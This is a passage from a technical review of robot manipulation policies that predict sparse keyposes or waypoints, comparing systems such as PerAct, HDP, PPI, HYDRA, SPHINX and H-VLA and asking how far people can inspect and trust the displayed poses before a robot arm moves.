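In the full test, where PerAct had to predict the keyposes, HDP averaged 80.2%. The paper gives 57.7% for PerAct with the normal planner, but the 11 scores in its table average 52.7%. The planner was ahead by four to six points on each of four tasks: lifting a saucepan lid, picking up a cup, opening a microwave and putting a knife on a board. HDP did much better on two hinged objects, raising a toilet seat 86% of the time and opening an oven 58% of the time, while the planner never did either.

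Ma and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, an extra PerAct output that chooses between the planner's usual path and a smooth curve. This raised the toilet-seat score from 0% to 80%, so some arcs don't need a learned path. It barely helped with the box or the oven, where the arm couldn't physically follow the curves the software drew. The knife score fell from 76% to 36%.

The fully dense policies did worst, averaging 18.4% for ACT and 15.2% for Diffusion Policy. They missed intermediate targets such as the drawer handle. These results support the claim that keyposes help when one policy has to learn many tasks from 100 demonstrations each, but they probably understate what dense policies can do, since neither policy exceeded 50% even at reaching for a target.

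A learned path can't make up for a bad keypose. RK-Diffuser opened the microwave 88% of the time with correct keyposes, but only 26% of the time with keyposes predicted by PerAct. The final gripper pose varies a lot across demonstrations of this task, and PerAct predicted it poorly.

HDP also opened a real oven in every attempt, after 10 demonstrations of each of the two stages. The door was stiff enough that a small deviation from the right arc could push the arm past its torque limit and make it stop.

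### What happens between keyframes

ChainedDiffuser and HDP use keyposes as destinations. In *Gripper Keypose and Object Pointflow as Interfaces for Bimanual Robotic Manipulation*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2025) present PPI, a two-arm system that instead uses keyposes as intermediate predictions to guide a dense policy.

One argument for predicting the motion is that keypose policies get no supervision between keyposes. A demonstration of wiping a plate may contain hundreds of recorded positions, but the policy never has to reproduce the curve they form. The planner then tends to connect the keyposes with a nearly straight line.

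Yang and colleagues see a weakness in dense policies too. Because each command closely resembles the last, a network can do well in training by continuing familiar movements from the arm's own position, without making much use of the object's location. Having only a few targets to predict forces a keypose policy to take that location into account.

PPI makes three kinds of prediction:

1. It predicts where 200 points on the object will be at the next four keyframes. At the start of the task, one pretrained model finds the object from its name and another outlines it, and the software samples the points inside the outline.
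2. It predicts the grippers' poses at the same four keyframes, using the object points.
3. It predicts the next 50 dense actions, using the keyposes and the object points.

Information flows only from earlier steps to later ones. The model learns all the predictions together, so the dense actions get a training signal at every frame.

The team tested PPI on seven tasks from RLBench2, a two-armed version of RLBench. It averaged 80.8%, compared with 64.7% for 3D Diffuser Actor, 26.0% for DP3, a dense diffusion policy that uses point clouds, and 15.4% for ACT. They then removed parts of PPI and took the best saved version of each variant:

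| Version | Lift ball | Lift tray | Open drawer | Average of 7 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyposes only | 94% | 12% | 36% | 49.0% |
| Dense actions only | 24% | 82% | 41% | 47.6% |
| Dense actions guided by keyposes | 81% | 86% | 29% | 53.6% |
| Dense actions guided by object points | 77% | 89% | 84% | 74.3% |
| Full PPI | 91% | 93% | 84% | 82.6% |

The first two rows have almost the same average, for opposite reasons. Lifting the ball depends on finding the right place to hold it, which suits keyposes. The tray has to stay level the whole way up, so both arms must move together, which correct endpoints don't guarantee.

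Adding keyposes to dense actions raised the average by 6 points, while adding object points raised it by almost 27. Most of PPI's advantage over a dense policy therefore came from predicting how the object would move.

The difference between finding an object and finishing the task was larger on real arms. Across four tasks, 3D Diffuser Actor found and picked up the right objects 65% of the time, against 50% for ACT and 57.5% for DP3. But it finished the task only 5% of the time, against 15% for ACT and 35% for DP3. In one task, the robot had to pick up a plate, pass it to the other arm and put it in a rack. 3D Diffuser Actor picked up the plate in all ten test arrangements but never got it into the rack, while PPI got it there in four. The team blames collisions that the keypose policy's movements didn't take into account.

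Software could show a person PPI's expected object positions along with its keyposes, which would reveal more about the planned motion than the keyposes alone. PPI uses the keyposes to predict its dense actions, but nothing makes the arms pass through them. On the real robot, PPI carried out only the first few of its 50 predicted actions before predicting again. It did this about 2.6 times a second, so a person could watch the keyposes change but would have no time to approve them.

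### Switching between the two

A robot can also use sparse poses for reaching and dense actions for contact. It then has to know when to switch, which it learns from people in both HYDRA and SPHINX.

In *HYDRA* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023), the demonstrator clicks a button on the controller to mark a waypoint and holds it down to mark a dense period. A person can also label the frames of existing recordings. The network learns to predict the mode, the waypoint and the dense action. When it predicts waypoint mode, the arm moves to the waypoint in a straight line. When it predicts dense mode, the arm executes one command and the policy chooses again.

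The labeller has to place waypoints so that the straight lines between them avoid obstacles. Otherwise, differences in labelling have a fairly small effect on success. On the square-nut task, HYDRA succeeded 90% of the time with one person's labels and 86% with a mixture of two people's labels. When people labelled only a quarter of the demonstrations and a network labelled the rest, success fell by about 10 percentage points.

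HYDRA also changes the training data. During the reaching periods, it replaces the demonstrator's commands with ones that head straight for the next waypoint, so the dense part of the network has fewer conflicting examples to learn from. Without this step, performance fell by 7 or 8 points on two simulated tasks.

After training on 100 demonstrations, HYDRA completed all the steps on a real coffee machine in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for a dense policy with a similar network. When a dense period failed, HYDRA often went back to the previous waypoint and tried again.

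To test whether the dense periods were necessary, Belkhale and colleagues trained versions of HYDRA that used only waypoints. These succeeded with the nut between 0% and 2% of the time. SPHINX later scored 86.5% on the same task with waypoints alone, which suggests that HYDRA's result applies only to the kinds of waypoints it tested. HYDRA's waypoint-only versions aimed for states one, two or five steps ahead, or used the labelled waypoints for reaching and the next recorded state for contact. SPHINX's demonstrators instead chose six poses that were enough to finish the task. The two systems also received different inputs, so the comparison isn't exact.

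SPHINX gets its mode labels from how a person demonstrates the task. They click on a relevant point in a 3D view, such as a mug handle, and drag a virtual gripper to the pose they want. The arm then moves there by itself. For delicate work, they steer the arm with a 3D mouse, and the software records dense mode as soon as the mouse moves. Both halves of the policy learn to predict which mode comes next.

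The waypoint half uses the point cloud to find objects across the table. The dense half is a diffusion policy that uses only the wrist camera's images, so clutter elsewhere in the scene hardly affects it. In a cup-stacking task with distracting objects added, SPHINX succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 1 of 10 for an ordinary diffusion policy.

One of the better arguments for predicting dense motion comes from Sundaresan and colleagues, who found that people couldn't demonstrate cup stacking, coffee making or toy train track assembly with waypoints alone. These tasks needed too much precision and quick correction. A policy therefore can't learn them from waypoint-only demonstrations, because people can't provide any.

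They also ran HYDRA on their own tasks, with a diffusion policy for its dense half, and it did worse than Diffusion Policy alone. Their coffee task had 60 demonstrations instead of 100, and the machine, cup and pod all moved between attempts. The waypoints HYDRA predicted directly from images were often inaccurate, and a hybrid policy needs good waypoints as much as a keypose policy does.

Sparse poses also allowed faster execution. A dense policy normally moves at the pace of its demonstrations, but a controller can move between waypoints at a different speed. With its waypoint controller running at twice the recorded speed, SPHINX stacked the cups in 9.2 seconds on average, compared with 15.6 for Diffusion Policy. At higher speeds the controller became imprecise, and its straight-line movements don't suit tasks that depend on fast, dynamic motion.

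A person could approve each of SPHINX's waypoints before the arm moves, since the display would need to show only the chosen point and a gripper beside it. Once SPHINX switches to dense actions, there is no such pose to approve. Most of its failures happened during this phase, when the gripper was slightly misaligned for a grasp or an insertion.

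## Keyposes inside vision-language-action models, and whether the robot follows them

Pretraining on images and text teaches a model to find the drawer named in an instruction, but not how far to turn a joint in the next 20 milliseconds, which a dense vision-language-action model (VLA) has to predict. The main argument for using keyposes in large models is that predicting a pose at the drawer handle is closer to what pretraining teaches. In several recent systems, a pretrained vision-language model (VLM) predicts where the gripper should go, and other software produces the movement.

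A motion planner either moves the arm to the predicted pose or reports a failure, but a trained network, as in ChainedDiffuser, may move the arm somewhere else.

### H-VLA's two models

H-VLA, which a Samsung team released in September 2026, has 7.7 billion parameters, nearly all of them in a pretrained VLM. Two small diffusion models produce its output. One predicts a keypose, called a "key-action" in H-VLA, as seven numbers, and the other predicts the next 16 small movements.

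H-VLA's training labels mark key-actions only at gripper changes and at the ends of recordings, so they include no pre-grasp pose. If a demonstrator grasps a drawer handle and pulls, the key-actions are the closed gripper at the handle and the end of the pull. If the demonstrator hooks the handle without closing the gripper, the only key-action is the end of the pull.

For two-armed robots, the team labels each arm separately. The two predicted poses can therefore belong to different moments, so a drawing of both might show a combination that the arms never hold at the same time.

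All poses use the camera's coordinates instead of the robot's:

T(gripper in camera) = T(base in camera) · T(gripper in base)

Each T is a position and rotation written as a matrix. A robot's coordinates usually start at its base, so two labs with differently mounted arms could record different numbers for scenes that look identical. In camera coordinates, a handle 60 cm in front of the lens has the same position in both labs. Using camera coordinates let the team train on about 183,000 recordings from four collections made with different robots.

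The conversion needs an accurate estimate of the camera's position and angle. An error of 2 degrees in the angle moves a point one metre away by about 3.5 cm. Such an error could be hard to spot in a drawing, because software can draw a camera-frame pose on the image without knowing where the robot's base is. The gripper could look correctly placed on the screen while the arm missed. *H-VLA* includes no systematic test of how much calibration errors matter.

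The second diffusion model generates movements from

p(A | f, v, w, s, k),

where A is the chunk of 16 movements and k is the key-action. The other inputs are the VLM's summary of the image and instruction (f), general image features (v), features from the wrist cameras (w) and the gripper's current pose (s). The chunk has 16 steps however far away the key-action is, so it can stop short of the pose or run past it. H-VLA then observes the scene again and predicts a new key-action and a new chunk.

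### What the key-actions contribute

The team tested H-VLA on a two-armed Agilex robot with three tasks: moving two bottles, handing a bottle from one arm to the other, and lifting a pot. The baselines included π0, its successor π0.5, and MolmoAct2, another recent VLA. Every model trained on the same 150 demonstrations.

| Policy | Familiar positions | Shifted positions | New scenes or objects |
|---|---|---|---|
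| H-VLA | 93% | 83% | 66% |
| π0 | 83% | 31% | 44% |
| π0.5 | 82% | 31% | 50% |
| MolmoAct2 | 70% | 36% | Not tested |

With shifted objects, H-VLA succeeded in 75 of 90 attempts, π0 and π0.5 in 28 of 90 each, and MolmoAct2 in 14 of 40, a gap far too large to be luck. But the test compares whole systems, which also differ in their coordinates, size and pretraining. H-VLA's pretraining included about 14,000 recordings from the same type of Agilex robot, which may have helped. In new scenes, π0 lifted the pot more often than H-VLA, in 13 of 18 attempts compared with 11.

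The team removed the parts one after another to separate their effects, and tested each version on SimplerEnv, which simulates two real robots. For the Google Robot, one setting matches the look of the real lab, and another varies things like lighting, textures and camera views.

| Version | Google Robot, matched | Google Robot, varied | WidowX robot, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full H-VLA | 91% | 84% | 81% |
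| Without mixed pretraining and two-stage training | 85% | 81% | 74% |
| Also without camera coordinates | 68% | 59% | 68% |
| Also without key-actions | 56% | 60% | 54% |

Removing camera coordinates lowered performance by 17, 22 and 6 points. Also removing key-actions lowered it by another 12 and 14 points in the matched settings but made no real difference in the varied one, which had by far the most test episodes. Key-actions may not have helped there because, without camera coordinates, a changed camera view makes the key-actions inaccurate too. The published tests can't confirm this because none of them removes only key-actions from the full model.

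The percentages also make the WidowX result look more certain than it is. Each version had only 96 attempts, so the 14-point drop amounts to 13 fewer successes. Seven of those were in block stacking, where successes fell from 10 of 24 attempts to 3 of 24.

The ablation in the last row removes both the key-action input to the motion model and the training to predict key-actions. Learning to predict key-actions could improve the VLM's features even if the motion model didn't use the pose it received. The ablation is therefore good evidence that training with key-actions can help a robot succeed, but much weaker evidence that the robot moves to the pose its key-action specifies.

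### Poses and movements written as text

A VLM can also write out positions as text, just as it answers a question. RoboPrompt, an early case from 2024, converted keyposes from a few demonstrations into text and gave them to an ordinary language model as examples. The model then wrote the poses for a new scene, with no training on robot data.

*3DWay* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLM to write waypoints as pixel coordinates. Because one pixel doesn't fix the depth, the model marks each waypoint in two camera views. Software then finds the 3D point where the two cameras' lines of sight meet or nearly meet. The training paths come from about 134,000 recordings and were simplified with the Douglas–Peucker algorithm.

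A person can read a 3DWay prediction as a row of dots from the start of the task to the end, which looks further ahead than one keypose. The two views also provide a rough check, because the two sets of dots disagree if their lines pass far from each other. The dots don't give the gripper's rotation. For simple tasks, the robot always grasps from above, and the dots determine its path because a planner moves it from one to the next. For harder tasks, Huang and colleagues give π0 the nearest few waypoints along with the robot's current state. π0 still chooses the movement, so the waypoints only influence the path.

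In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the VLM writes each movement as a line of numbers. Their system, EASG, draws the gripper's axes on the wrist camera's image and measures the distance to the nearest surface ahead. One example line specifies a 6 cm movement mostly in the direction the gripper points, a 45-degree turn about that direction, and an open gripper. Inverse kinematics converts the line into joint angles, and the VLM gets a new image before writing the next line.

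A 27-billion-parameter model with no robot training succeeded in 79.4% of attempts at six simple tasks, such as picking up a banana and closing a laptop. Four vision-language-action models needed around 30 demonstrations per task to do as well. Success fell to zero without the drawn axes or the distance measurement.

EASG's lines are unusually easy to read because each gives a direction, a distance in centimetres and an angle in degrees. But each line covers only one short movement, so a reader may not be able to tell whether a gripper moving 6 cm across a table is heading for the banana or the cucumber beside it.

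In *World Action Agent*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the planner and gave the VLM a preview. The VLM proposes a target pose, the planner looks for a path, and the software draws a translucent image of the arm at the target. The VLM can then adjust the pose any number of times before the robot moves. In one example, it turned a grasp until the planner found a path, then shifted it towards the object's handle. A person could use the preview in the same way, although it was designed for the model.

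| System | What a person can read | What turns it into movement |
|---|---|---|
| H-VLA | The next keypose, with rotation and gripper state | A trained network that also receives images |
| 3DWay, used directly | Positions along the whole path | A planner, with the gripper pointing down |
| 3DWay with π0 | Positions along the whole path | π0, which also receives images |
| EASG | One short movement | Inverse kinematics |
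| World Action Agent | The whole arm at its next target | A planner, then small corrections |

### Why H-VLA's arm could go elsewhere

Suppose two blocks lie on a table, the instruction specifies the left-hand one, and the predicted keypose is at the right-hand one. With PerAct, the planner would move the arm to the right-hand block. The displayed keypose accurately shows where the arm will go, so a person who stops the arm has prevented a mistake.

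H-VLA's motion model receives the wrong keypose too, but it also receives features from the images and the instruction, which point to the left block. Those features are enough to act on, since the version without key-actions still succeeded between 54% and 60% of the time in the ablation. The arm might therefore go to the left block, the right block or somewhere in between.

Training does little to settle whether the motion model follows the keypose or the instruction. The model trains on true keyposes, which come from the same recordings as the images and movements and so always agree with them. It never has to choose between a keypose at one block and an instruction that names another. At run time, the first diffusion model predicts the keypose and is sometimes wrong. Those are the cases in which a person most needs the display to show accurately what the robot will do.

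Small errors in predicted keyposes cause a similar problem. The true keypose is where the demonstrator's gripper went, but a predicted one might be 2 cm off. Unlike ChainedDiffuser's second network, H-VLA's motion model is not trained on imperfect keyposes.

H-VLA may still follow its keyposes closely. During training, the true keypose specifies exactly where the movement ends, so the network might learn to rely on it heavily. But H-VLA's design doesn't guarantee that the robot will follow the keyposes, whereas HDP's design does for the gripper path.

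Watching the robot wouldn't show whether it follows the keypose either, because both of H-VLA's diffusion models use the VLM's summary of the scene. When that summary points to the left block, the keypose and the movement will usually agree, even if the keypose has no influence. The only way to find out is to change the keypose while keeping everything else the same.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies driving models that write a short explanation before steering. It calls reasoning functional if it improves performance, and faithful if it reflects how the model actually chose its action. In a faithful model, replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" should make the car turn right, and the original image should not be able to keep it in its lane by another route. H-VLA has such a route from the image to the robot's action.

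### Erasing the waypoints

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) report the closest test so far in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*. They adapted π0.5 so that its VLM outputs up to seven waypoints, each with a target pose, a gripper state and a number of time steps. A smaller network then generates the movement to each waypoint. As in H-VLA, this network also receives image and language features.

The waypoints come from AWE, with an extra one added at every gripper change. Many of them therefore mark bends in the robot's path rather than task events. They are also close together, with a median gap of seven time steps in the longest simulated tasks.

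Xie and colleagues erased each waypoint by replacing its target pose with the arm's current one, while leaving the images, the instruction and the random noise unchanged. They measured the effect on the movement as

S = (median change when the waypoint changes) / (median change when only the noise changes).

The denominator accounts for the network's normal variation from run to run. Another measure, U, is the drop in success when every target pose is erased throughout the task.

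Erasing a waypoint changed the movement 0.6% as much as drawing new noise did, and it didn't lower the success rate in 500 simulated episodes. Swapping the main camera image changed the movement 281% as much as new noise did, and swapping the instruction changed it 158% as much. The network had evidently learned to use the images and the instruction but not the waypoint's position, so the waypoints a person watched would have had almost no effect on the arm.

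The team then tried to make the network use the waypoints. When they fed the waypoint directly into every layer, the network could reproduce the demonstrated movements in training just by heading for it, so it attended much less to the images and mostly failed at run time. Their final version, normalized goal modulation, also feeds the waypoint into every layer, but only during the early, coarse part of denoising. In training, it adds noise to the waypoint and sometimes hides it, so the network still has to use the images.

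| How the network receives the waypoint | Change in movement when erased (S) | Success with waypoints | Success with waypoints erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an ordinary input | 0.6% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Fed into every layer without limits | 348% | 15% | About 1% |
| Normalized goal modulation | 42.6% | 96.2% | 88.8% |

The last row shows a real improvement, but the waypoints still don't control the arm. Erased waypoints are equivalent to commands to stay put, so a motion planner following them would never move the arm and would fail every task. With the same erased waypoints, the improved network still succeeded 88.8% of the time.

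Some independence from the waypoints is useful, because it lets the network correct a waypoint by a centimetre based on its view of the handle. The version that depended most on its waypoints was also by far the worst at the tasks. A correction that small is harmless to a person checking the poses, but they would be misled if the arm switched to the other block. Erasing a waypoint can't show whether the network would make a small correction or switch blocks, because it doesn't give the arm an alternative target.

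The results apply to one system, and Xie and colleagues trained each version only once. H-VLA could behave differently, since its targets are fewer and more distant and it combines its inputs differently. Still, π0.5 with waypoints performed well on ordinary tests while ignoring the waypoints, so H-VLA's high success rates don't show that it follows its key-actions.

The same experiments showed that a large model can be slow to write out waypoints. On a real robot, writing them one number at a time took 1.1 seconds for about half a second of movement, so the arms stood still 71% of the time. Producing each waypoint in a single pass cut the 1.1 seconds to an eighth of a second.

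### Editing lines and sentences

Other researchers have changed a robot's drawn paths or written reasoning. *MolmoAct* (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents a VLA that predicts a rough depth map, then a line of up to five points showing where the gripper will go in the camera image, and then the action. A user can draw a different line to redirect the arm. In one test, the robot began moving towards one of two bowls, and people tried to send it to the other. Drawing a line scored 75%, which was 33 points higher than giving a new instruction in words.

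The test is small, with 15 trials per model, scored by progress through the task. The user's line is added to the camera image, and MolmoAct then generates the action directly, without predicting a line of its own. It had trained on many recordings with lines drawn on the images, so it had learned to follow them. The test shows that people can steer the arm by drawing, but not whether MolmoAct's own line determines what the arm does when nobody intervenes.

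*HAMSTER* (2025), in which a VLM draws a 2D path for a separate policy to follow, lists failures to follow the path as their own category. It gives two causes: a 2D path doesn't show whether a point is above an object or behind it, and nothing strictly forces the policy to follow the path. Its successor, *3D HAMSTER* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), addresses the first cause by adding depth to the path and inserting the path's points, coloured by their order, into the policy's input point cloud. This puts the path in the right place in 3D, but the policy can still depart from it.

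The largest editing experiment concerns written reasoning. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, which writes a few sentences about the scene and the next movement before each chunk of actions. They replaced object names in the instruction, in the reasoning or in both, and ran 600 simulated episodes for each combination. All ten tasks took place in the same scene, so the picture alone didn't show which task the robot was supposed to do.

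Success fell by 85.8 points when the instruction was wrong and the reasoning was based on it. Restoring the correct reasoning while leaving the instruction wrong recovered 47.8 of those points. Success fell by 20.8 points when the instruction was correct but the reasoning had the wrong object names. Both the reasoning and the instruction affect what the arm does, and neither fully overrides the other.

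How strongly the reasoning influences the robot's actions depends on the model. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier test of GraspVLA, a model for grasping, in which the reasoning and the instruction described different tasks. The robot did the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never did the one in the instruction. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) also reports that reasoning strongly influences the action when the model has to produce the reasoning first.

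These results are more encouraging than those of Xie and colleagues, but they may not carry over to keyposes, which consist entirely of spatial information. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports that DeepThinkVLA responded to changed object names but hardly at all to changes in spatial terms or step order.

No published study seems to have moved one predicted keypose to a different object, kept everything else the same, and measured where a learned motion model took the arm. H-VLA would suit this test because its key-action is a separate input of seven numbers per arm. In the example with two blocks, a researcher could replace the keypose at the left block with one at the right block and record how far from each block the gripper closed. Repeating this with shifts of 1, 5 and 20 cm would show whether the network corrects small errors while still going to the block on the display.

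## What a person can learn from a few predicted poses

When a motion planner moves the arm, the predicted keypose is where the gripper will try to go. The viewer still has to tell a good keypose from a bad one. *Perceiver-Actor* describes people doing this during runs on the real robot and at the end of training.

Shridhar and colleagues watched PerAct's score maps live during the runs to make sure the next action was safe. The paper mentions this in one sentence and doesn't report how many bad actions they caught.

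They also used the maps to judge whether the policy had trained for long enough, because testing every saved version on a real arm is slow and expensive. They took scenes from the training demonstrations, changed the instruction and checked the new map. If the demonstration shows a marker going into a mug and the new instruction names the bowl, the bright spot should move to the bowl. If it stays on the mug, the policy has probably memorised the scene and is not using the instruction.

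The robot doesn't have to move for this test, and PerAct takes about 0.45 seconds per prediction, so a person can try many instructions in a few minutes. But the test uses familiar scenes, so a policy could pass and still fail with new objects. In a small test on the drawer task, handles of a different shape did not affect PerAct's performance, but handles with new colours and textures reduced it.

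### What a bright spot means

The brightest spot on a score map is where the gripper will go, and the other bright spots are the positions that scored next highest. When the table held several yellow blocks or several cups, PerAct's maps had several bright spots.

An extra peak can be harmless or a warning sign. Peaks on a red cup and a blue cup are both correct if the instruction is to pick up a cup, but if it is to pick up the red cup, the peak on the blue one means that the policy came close to choosing the wrong cup. The two maps could look identical, so a viewer needs the instruction to interpret them.

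How strong a rival looks also depends on whether the software colours the map by raw score or by softmax probability. Suppose two cups score 10 and 9, and everything else scores far lower. The cups look almost equally bright on a map of raw scores, but their probabilities are 73% and 27%. If the scores were 10 and 5, the second cup would still be half as bright as the first on the raw map, but its probability would be 0.7%, too low to see on a map of probabilities.

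Neither number measures the chance that the grasp will work. PerAct learns only from successful demonstrations, so a grasp that will slip can still get a very high score.

A map also doesn't show why the policy chose its target. Shridhar and colleagues noticed that PerAct tended to choose some objects over equally good ones, such as the mug at the front, and they attribute this to biases in the training data. Such a bias is harmless when either mug will do, but it matters more when the instruction is specific. They warn, for example, that a policy trained on too many demonstrations of blue blocks going onto yellow ones might tend to repeat that move regardless of the instruction.

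When the instruction happens to ask for blue on yellow, the biased policy's map is correct and looks just like the map of a policy that followed the instruction. Changing the instruction would reveal the difference. Each prediction takes half a second, so software could make that comparison before every movement, although Shridhar and colleagues describe it only as a check on training.

### One pose at a time

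PerAct and RVT predict only the next keypose, so the viewer never sees the whole plan. Some mistakes are still obvious. For example, if the robot is reaching for the top drawer instead of the bottom one, the first pose will show it.

Other errors show up too late. In RLBench's task of hanging cups on a holder, each cup's handle has to line up exactly with a spoke. A grasp could look good but hold the cup at an angle that makes it impossible to hang. The viewer would approve the grasp and discover the problem a pose or two later, after the robot had lifted the cup.

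The software can't display the rest of the plan, because these policies don't make one. Goyal and colleagues moved the target block while RVT-2 was partway through a stacking task, and the policy adjusted at its next prediction. In simulation, it tried again when a block fell off the stack. A full list of poses that a viewer had approved at the start would have been wrong after either event.

### Which failures a drawing would expose

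Goyal and colleagues also classified RVT-2's failures on a real arm, where it failed in 28 of 80 attempts across eight tasks. They report the causes as percentages for each task, which are converted to counts below. Nobody tested whether a viewer would have noticed a problem, so the right-hand column is inferred from the paper's short descriptions.

| What went wrong | Failures | Would a drawing of the next pose show it in time? |
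|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong marker or block | 8 | Yes, if the viewer can tell the objects apart |
| Didn't go to the goal | 5 | Probably, unless the pose was right and the arm failed to reach it |
| Failed to grasp the object | 3 | Perhaps, if the gripper was badly placed, but not if the object slipped |
| Missed the top of the hand-sanitiser pump | 2 | Perhaps, in a close-up |
| Made a small error inserting a peg or plug | 10 | Probably not |

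On this reading, a careful viewer could have caught somewhere between 8 and 18 of the 28 failures.

The mix of failures depends on the task. In five fairly ordinary tasks, such as stacking blocks and putting a marker in a mug, wrong objects caused 8 of the 14 failures. The other three tasks, which involved inserting pegs and a plug, also produced 14 failures, but 10 were small placement errors and none involved the wrong object. A drawing of the pose is therefore most useful for tasks that need little precision.

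It can be hard to tell even that a predicted pose targets the wrong object. Six of the eight errors involved markers. Goyal and colleagues suspect that RVT-2 confused them because they are thin, so only a few points in the point cloud show their colour. A person looking at a gripper drawn in the same point cloud would have only the same few points to tell the markers apart. Drawing the gripper over an ordinary photograph would help, as would looking at the table.

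The insertion errors are hard to see because they are so small. If a screen shows a metre-wide workspace across 1,000 pixels, a 1 mm error is one pixel wide. RVT-2's zoomed-in views would enlarge it, but the viewer would also need to know exactly where the hole is. The drawing takes the hole's position from the same depth camera that the policy uses, so a measurement error would shift the hole and the predicted pose together, and the two would still appear to line up.

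Catching a mistake is useful only if the robot can then do better. If viewers had stopped all eight wrong-object errors and every repeat attempt had worked, RVT-2's success rate would have risen from 65% to 75%. But if run again on the same scene, the policy would most likely select the same wrong marker, so someone would have to reword the instruction, rearrange the table or set the target by hand.

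### Open or closed

PerAct's most common failure on the real robot is a wrong gripper state, which a person can see in a drawing of the whole gripper but not in a map of positions. The drawing has to show the fingers as they will be once the arm has arrived.

The viewer also has to know whether the gripper should be open or closed at each pose. A gripper just in front of a drawer handle, where it should be open, looks much like one at the handle, where it should close. PerAct scores both options, so a display could also flag nearly equal scores, such as 55% for open and 45% for closed. Without a flag, a viewer concentrating on the gripper's position could easily overlook whether its fingers are open or closed.

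Sundaresan, Belkhale and colleagues (2023), in *KITE*, trained PerAct on their own tabletop tasks and again found that wrong gripper states were its most common failure. They also published pictures of its predictions for a cabinet with several drawers. In two, the prediction was on the wrong handle. In another, it was on the right handle but slightly off, which can be enough to make the grasp fail.

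A viewer who knew which drawer the robot should open could quickly reject a predicted pose at the wrong handle. A pose slightly off the right handle is harder to spot. The published pictures of PerAct's predictions show the demonstrator's pose for comparison, but a person watching a live robot doesn't have that reference.

PerAct opened the correct drawer in only 1 of 12 attempts, but these pictures may exaggerate how often it goes wrong. It was the comparison method in this study and was trained for 7,200 iterations, while the main simulated policy in its original paper was trained for 600,000.

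KITE gives the viewer something simpler to check. It marks one pixel in the camera image, such as a point on the named drawer handle, and a second network then works out the gripper's pose. Sundaresan and colleagues tested it on picking up objects by a named part and recorded 24 failures. In 9 of them, KITE marked a matching part on the wrong side, such as the left handle of a pair of pliers instead of the right. In 8 it marked the wrong place altogether, and the other 7 came from a bad gripper angle or a slip.

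A person shown the marked pixel could therefore have caught up to 17 of the 24 failures before the arm moved. This would have helped much less when KITE made coffee, because most of those failures were problems such as a partly inserted pod or a slipping mug, which a picture of the target doesn't show. The same was true of RVT-2's failures on delicate tasks.

### How well people judge a displayed motion

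No published study seems to have tested how well people catch a keypose policy's mistakes. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people saw a robot's planned movement before the robot moved.

Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*, asked 32 people to judge 14 movements of a robot arm over a table of blocks. Half of the movements would hit the blocks, though the participants didn't know the proportion. Each person judged the movements in three ways:

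| What the person saw | Correct judgements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| The real arm moving, with a stop button | 60% | Not comparable |
| A 3D model on a monitor, with the arm's future positions | 66% | 19.4 seconds |
| The same future positions through a headset, drawn over the real table | 76% | 12.0 seconds |

Guessing would score 50%. The headset was clearly better than the monitor, but the monitor's lead over no preview was small enough to be due to chance. Many participants found it awkward to move the virtual camera with a mouse, while the headset let them walk around the table.

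(The study's first version, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017), *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, says that the headset cut the time by 62%. The times above give a saving of 38%, and 62% is the share that remained.)

A score map on a screen is more like the monitor than the headset, so these results are discouraging for live inspection. They seem even more discouraging for a robot that is usually right. Suppose only 5 of every 100 movements are bad and people judge 66% of good and bad movements alike correctly. They would catch about 3 of the 5 bad movements and wrongly reject about 32 of the 95 good ones. People would probably learn to approve more often, but then they would miss more bad movements.

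Checking also takes time. At 19 seconds per keypose, a person would need about a minute to approve the three for opening a drawer and nearly five minutes to approve the 15 or so for stacking blocks.

People may well do better with keyposes than these figures suggest. Rosen and colleagues arranged the blocks to hide one another, and it is harder to tell whether an arm will clear a block than to tell which of two mugs it is about to grasp. Their participants were also new to the task, while Shridhar and colleagues knew their own robot well.

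Rosen and colleagues noticed that the virtual arm shown in a headset drifted by several centimetres over long periods of use. That much drift would make a preview of a peg insertion useless, and on a crowded table it could show the virtual gripper over the wrong object.

How a movement is drawn also affects what a person can learn from it. Rosen and colleagues first tried an animation, but people had to watch it several times to inspect the whole movement. They also considered drawing only the gripper's path, which would be simple to read but would leave out the rest of the arm, including the elbow, which can also hit a block. They settled on a series of whole arms, coloured from light to dark to show the direction of travel. A single keypose shows less of the movement than any of these drawings.

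### Other robots and other displays

*Mediating Human-Robot Interactions with Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality* (Szafir, 2019) uses the term "motion inference problem" for people's difficulty in understanding when, where and how a robot will move. A keypose shows a person only where the robot will move.

*Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* (Walker, Hedayati, Szafir and colleagues, 2018) tested previews of a flying robot's movements. According to Wei's seminar slides, the 60 participants were split between four display designs and a group that wore the headset but saw no graphics. Several of the designs made people significantly more efficient at their work. VRROOM's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers* reports that the most successful design drew the planned path with its waypoints. This is encouraging for sparse displays, but the participants were working around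 the robot and didn't have to approve its plans.

A preview can also let people help the robot. In *Mixed Reality as Communication Medium for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), participants working beside a two-armed Baxter robot had fewer accidental collisions with it when they could see what it was about to do. They were also more likely to nudge a badly placed tool into a better position before the robot tried to grasp it. Without the preview, they tended to leave the tool alone, and the grasp sometimes failed. A displayed keypose could help in the same way, because someone who sees that the gripper is about to close beside a mug can move the mug.

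Viewers can also be wrong about what the robot has seen. In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025), 41 people tried to request objects within a robot's field of view. They chose correctly 66% of the time without help and 95% when virtual blocks marked the edges of the view at the table. Markers near the robot's eyes raised the score to only 71%. On average, people were about as confident with no display as with the best one, despite making far more mistakes.

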